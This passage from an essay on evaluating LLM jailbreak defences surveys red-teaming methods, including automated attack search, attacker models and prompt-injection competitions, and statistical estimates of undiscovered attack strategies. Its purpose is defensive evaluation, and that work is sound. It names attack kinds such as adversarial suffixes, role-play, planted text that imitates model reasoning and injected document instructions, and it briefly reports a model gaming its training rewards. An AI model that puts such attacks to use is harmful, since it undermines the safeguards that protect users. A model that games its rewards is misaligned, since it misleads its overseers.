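The check applies to what attackers can do, not to the method they use. Someone with a model's weights can also type ordinary messages, so if a gradient search on the weights succeeds on 10% of requests and people in a chat window succeed on 40%, an attacker with the weights can achieve at least 40%. The evaluator can correct the 10% figure by giving the stronger attacker every attack that worked for the weaker one. A higher success rate for the stronger attacker does not prove that the test is good, since all the searches may be poor.

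Held-out testing checks a defence against families of attack that the developer didn't use to build it, as ImageNet-UA does for image classifiers. For a chatbot, the developer might train on adversarial suffixes and role-play, while the evaluator tests translations and split requests. If the defence works much better against the attacks used in training than against the others, it has probably learned to recognise particular attacks.

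The evaluator has to divide the attacks by family. If she puts half of the suffixes from one search in each group, the held-out half will resemble the training half and the defence will look more general than it is. She also needs new families from time to time, because developers who see their held-out scores will start working to raise them. Even a new held-out family is already known to somebody, and its attacks may not be tuned to the defence. The held-out score is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than a score on the training families, but it can't replace an adaptive attack.

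### What to report

The evaluator should report every variant's success rate, along with the best, mean and union rates that Maple and colleagues propose. These invented results show why she should also include repeated attempts as a control.

| Measurement | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| Original setting, one attempt | 8% |
| Twelve settings, one attempt each: lowest and highest | 2% and 21% |
| Mean of the twelve settings | 9% |
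| Any of the twelve settings | 34% |
| Original setting, 12 attempts | 15% |
| Strongest setting, 12 attempts | 30% |

The mean is close to her original 8%, so someone who saw only the mean would conclude that the conventions hardly mattered. The union is 34%, compared with 15% for the same number of attempts at the original setting. But repeating the strongest setting reaches 30%, so most of the gain seems to come from that setting rather than from variety. A developer should first find out what makes that setting strong.

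The mean also depends on which settings she chose. Her array gives every value about the same weight, whereas real attackers may use some far more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest combining failure rates with estimates of how often such requests occur in real use. In their illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in estimated risk. They also propose treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. Nobody has established how large that margin should be for a chatbot, so the evaluator would have to justify her choice.

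Finally, she should name what she did not vary. Yu and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak benchmark that openly excludes manipulation over several turns. Her statement might read: "We tested 100 requests in English and Chinese, with up to 30 attempts each. We did not test audio, connected tools, stored memory, conversations longer than three messages, or attackers who had studied the chatbot's filters." A customer whose product reads email would know from the second sentence that they need another test.

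## Searching beyond the listed assumptions

An evaluator can name only the omissions she has thought of. To find others, she needs sources of attacks that don't depend on her list, such as automated searches that reward variety, outside testers and competitions, or records of how people use and attack deployed systems. All of these produce many successful attacks, but most may be new examples of kinds she already knows.

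### Automated search that rewards variety

A search that rewards only success tends to settle on one attack that works and repeat it with small changes. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to avoid this in tests of language models. It builds on MAP-Elites, a method that stores the best solutions found so far in the cells of a predefined grid (*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, 2026). Rainbow Teaming's grid has kinds of harm, such as fraud, along one side and styles of attack, such as role play, along the other. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell, and the new prompt replaces the one already there if a judge finds it more effective. Even if the search fills every cell, it can't add a kind of harm or style of attack that the designer left out.

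Filling many cells doesn't guarantee varied attacks. *OpenRT* (2026) measured the diversity of the prompts that different attack methods produce. Rainbow Teaming scored below 0.001 because its prompts for different requests were nearly identical. PAIR scored 0.787, although it does not reward variety. Rainbow Teaming's score may partly reflect how *OpenRT* ran it. A high score is also weak evidence of varied attacks, since two very different texts can rely on the same trick.

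*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed grid with a growing library of attacks. One AI agent searches for papers from the past year, scores them for novelty and reported success, and writes code for the most promising attacks. It also combines ideas from several papers into new proposals. If an attack succeeds on less than 30% of a sample of HarmBench requests, the agent revises it before adding it to the library. A second agent chooses attacks to use together, based on a record of what has worked before.

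AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the next best method, and 18% for Rainbow Teaming. (The paper says AutoRedTeamer did better on every model, but its results for GPT-4o show AutoDAN-Turbo at 76% and AutoRedTeamer at 69%.) These figures measure how often the attacks succeeded, not how new they were. Zhou, Wu and colleagues also report that their test cases are as varied as human-written ones across 314 risk categories, but those categories sort harmful requests by topic, not by method of attack.

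Because the agent starts from published work, it mainly shortens the delay between publication and testing. In 2025 it would have found many papers on adversarial suffixes and hardly any that moved the adversarial text to the front. The 30% rule could also work against a new kind of attack that rarely succeeds at first.

Later methods differ in how much the designer fixes in advance. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell with a named strategy and an encoding. This makes the results easier for defenders to read but shrinks the search space. *AutoPI* takes its categories from PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections that Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present in *SoK*. Its six classes describe how the planted text subverts the model, for example by appearing to come from a trusted source. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately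 leave out how the text reaches the model, so nothing in the taxonomy directs a search to move an instruction from an email to a file name. *Incremental Speciation* groups prompts by the compatibility of their texts instead of using a grid. This removes the designer's categories, but the search still varies only the prompt.

Coverage measures have the same weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six preset threat categories a search reaches, so a search could reach all six and still miss a category that isn't on the list.

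Developers can also train a model to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned by attacking other models while they learned to resist. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, and training against many defenders helped. Attacks found against one of nine models did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit different weaknesses.

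GPT-Red also discovered an attack new to its developers, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. Another group found the same attack around the same time. This is good evidence that automated search can find a new kind of wording. On scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red also found more working attacks than the human participants had. But it could normally change only one tool response or a few files, and the researchers usually chose in advance where it could make those changes. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

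Training an attacker model does not by itself make its attacks more varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), successful attacks from an untrained model were on average slightly more diverse than those from the best trained attackers. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender during training delayed the loss of attack diversity but made no difference by the 24th iteration.

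### Outside testers and competitions

Testers from outside a company may not share its habits. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of what such testers found. Some got sexual images past the defences of the image generator DALL-E by using "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Others found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A list of attacks would probably have missed this, because it could happen without an attacker.

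Both examples are good evidence that outsiders can find new kinds of failure. They don't show how often this happens, since OpenAI picked them and gives no count of new and familiar findings. OpenAI's staff generally choose the first areas to test, though outside experts can broaden them. CSET points out that blind spots can arise because a company's predictions about its model shape who joins the red team and which scenarios they test. A team of outsiders can therefore inherit the company's assumptions through its instructions. For exploratory work, though, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions to test the model as they choose.

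The mix of testers matters too. More computer scientists like those Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed might mostly produce more of the same attacks. OpenAI looks for testers with different professions, languages and locations, and has used scientists to test its models' advice on laboratory work.

Some teams divide the work between people and software. At OpenAI, people may write the first examples and a program then generates many more. Bullwinkel and colleagues say Microsoft's automation tool, PyRIT, helped their team cover a wider range of risks. This arrangement is good for measuring how widely a new attack works, but the program mostly generates more examples of attacks that people have already found. Chouldechova and colleagues regard manual work as critical for finding new kinds of attack.

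Public competitions bring in many more people. In the one that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the number of successful attacks grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts. This growth may not reflect new kinds of attack, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so anyone could change one character in a successful text and submit it again. The organisers also fixed where the attacker's text went, so the 272,000 attempts don't show what would have happened if participants had chosen the place themselves.

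Prizes can also narrow a search. In their competition against published defences, Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, and other participants could take over the prize with a shorter one. This rewards people for shortening an attack that already works. An organiser who wanted to find new attack dimensions could instead pay for the first success of each kind and let participants choose how to attack.

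Competitions reach attacks that benchmarks neglect. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets of prompt injections and classified thousands of the attacks by mechanism. They found that participants in LLMail-Inject, a competition to hijack an email assistant, favoured mechanisms that the standard benchmarks underrepresented. The mechanisms were already known, but an evaluator who relied on the benchmarks would have tested them too little.

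In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, which rewards novelty more directly than a prize for the most successful attacks. Participants can also choose how to attack the product. But the company decides which flaws qualify, so researchers have little reason to spend weeks on a kind of attack that its rules exclude.

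### Ordinary use and real attacks

Ordinary users don't follow a tester's conventions, so their conversations can reveal failures that testers weren't looking for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replays real users' prompts to a new model before release and has the replies audited. It reports that this would have exposed "calculator hacking", a new way GPT-5.1 gamed its training rewards, before the model went into use. That problem was already known when the test was done, and auditors may find it harder to recognise one that nobody has named. Old prompts also can't contain attacks on a feature that didn't exist when users wrote them.

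Records of deliberate attacks seem less promising at first. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. It concludes that users' strategies have stayed the same and that academic research may be the only source of truly novel, highly complex jailbreaks.

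But complexity is a poor guide to novelty. Moving a string from the end of a prompt to the front doesn't make the prompt more complex, and Lin and colleagues discovered the effect of one extra space by mistake. Chat logs also contain only attacks made through the chat, and attackers who hide instructions elsewhere leave other traces. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 prompt injections, although a scan can count only those it detects.

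### Estimating what remains unseen

Since no search finds everything, the evaluator may want to estimate how much hers has missed. Suppose she collects 200 successful attacks and sorts them into 40 strategies, 15 of which appear only once. The Good-Turing estimator gives the probability that the next success will use a new strategy as

number of strategies seen once / number of successes = 15 / 200 = 7.5%.

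I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his work with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park.

Of the 200 successes, 15 used a strategy that none of the other 199 used. If the next success comes from the same process as the earlier ones, it has about the same chance, 15 in 200, of using a new strategy. This estimate runs slightly high because the next success could repeat one of the strategies seen only once, which would no longer be new. In one simulation in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%.

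The 7.5% is a share of successful attempts, not of all attempts. If only 2% of attempts succeed, as in two of the competitions in Damianakis and Psounis's collection, about one attempt in 670 would reveal a new strategy.

A related formula, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, estimates how many strategies are missing. It uses f₁, the number seen once, and f₂, the number seen twice:

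missing strategies ≈ f₁² / (2 f₂).

If eight strategies appeared twice, this gives 15² / 16, or about 14 missing strategies, for an estimated total of 54. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses similar methods to estimate how often a deployed model will encounter conditions it has little data on, describes Chao's figure as a lower bound.

Both estimates depend on how the evaluator sorts the attacks. The Good-Turing estimate would probably be zero if she used only six broad classes, because each would appear many times, but it would be 100% if she counted every different text as a separate strategy. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not prevent it.

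Software testers already use these estimates. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares fuzzing to ecologists sampling insects in a rain forest and treats each path through the program's code as a species. When he ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for 12 hours, 447 paths appeared exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it was about 0.8 in a million.

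The fuzzer had not crashed the library. Because a crash would have counted as a new species, the same figures also put an upper limit on the estimated chance that the next input would cause a crash. A tester can therefore learn from a search that finds no bugs, as long as it finds plenty of other things to count.

An evaluator who recalculates the estimate after every test, and stops when it looks low enough, will sometimes stop only because the results so far were lucky. Li, Hays and colleagues devised an upper bound that stays valid however often she checks. They tested it in 1,000 simulated runs on recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. The bound held at every step in 97.3% of runs, compared with a target of 95%.

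It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new type of failure. Using a cheap, imperfect judge for most sessions reduced the number that needed a reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943. Certifying a lower chance would take more sessions.

### Comparing two teams

Capture-recapture gets its name from ecologists who catch animals, mark and release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software in which one team finds vulnerabilities without fixing them and a second team searches the same code.

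Suppose one team finds 30 weaknesses in a chatbot and another finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the weaknesses too, then its 24 imply a total of

30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, so about 18 remain.

This calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a weakness the first team found than any other weakness. Invented cases show what happens when that assumption fails, or when neither team can reach some of the weaknesses.

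| Situation | First team | Second team | Both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent teams, equally difficult weaknesses | 30 | 24 | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Both teams start from the same published attacks | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 60 |
| Teams work separately, but 40 weaknesses are easy and 60 are hard | 30 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 100 |
| Another 40 weaknesses need an uploaded document, which neither team tries | 30 | 24 | 12 | 60 | 100 |

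In the second case, the shared starting point raises the overlap to 18, and the estimated number of unfound weaknesses is only four when the true number is 24. The third case shows that teams can produce an underestimate without communicating. Each team finds an easy weakness 60% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, so both mostly find the easy ones. Teams with deliberately different specialities would overlap too little, making the estimate too high, which is better for a safety claim than an estimate that is too low.

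The last case is the hardest to detect because the teams get the same results as in the first case. More searching of the same kind would improve the estimate of the 60 weaknesses that typed messages can reach, but it would never reveal the other 40.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* also mentions planting flaws to measure how many the testers find. An evaluator could use this to check her teams, but she can plant only the kinds of flaw she has thought of.

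### When a clean result is evidence

Böhme says his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. He compares this limit to a survey of the world's rain forests that never visits Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. Even within that limit, a search can suddenly start finding more. Shortly before the sixth hour of his experiment, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then the fuzzer reached a new part of the program, and by the end of the week it had found 5,392 paths.

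Attackers add a further difficulty because they choose their inputs. A failure that ordinary users meet once in a million sessions can happen every time for someone who knows how to cause it. Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for differences between test inputs and those seen after release, but only if the evaluator knows how much more common each input will be after release and that ratio has an upper limit. The ratio has no limit for an input that attackers use and the tests never include, so no reweighting can help.

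The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, warns that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that such warnings do not prove that clean results are worthless, and calculates when those results are informative.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers at either a high rate p or a lower rate q. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the high rate are multiplied by

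[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the factor is about 0.07. An evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely should give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. So the warning holds for rare harms but is too sweeping for common ones, provided that the prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

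Kaur extends the formula to adaptive red teaming by letting p and q be the chances that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and a safe one. If p is 90% and q is 10%, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value, so a few skilled attempts can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts.

The same formula also applies to blind spots. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether her chatbot obeys harmful instructions in uploaded documents, but her red team only types messages. The team is just as likely to succeed whether or not the chatbot has that weakness, so p equals q and the factor is 1, no matter how many messages it sends.
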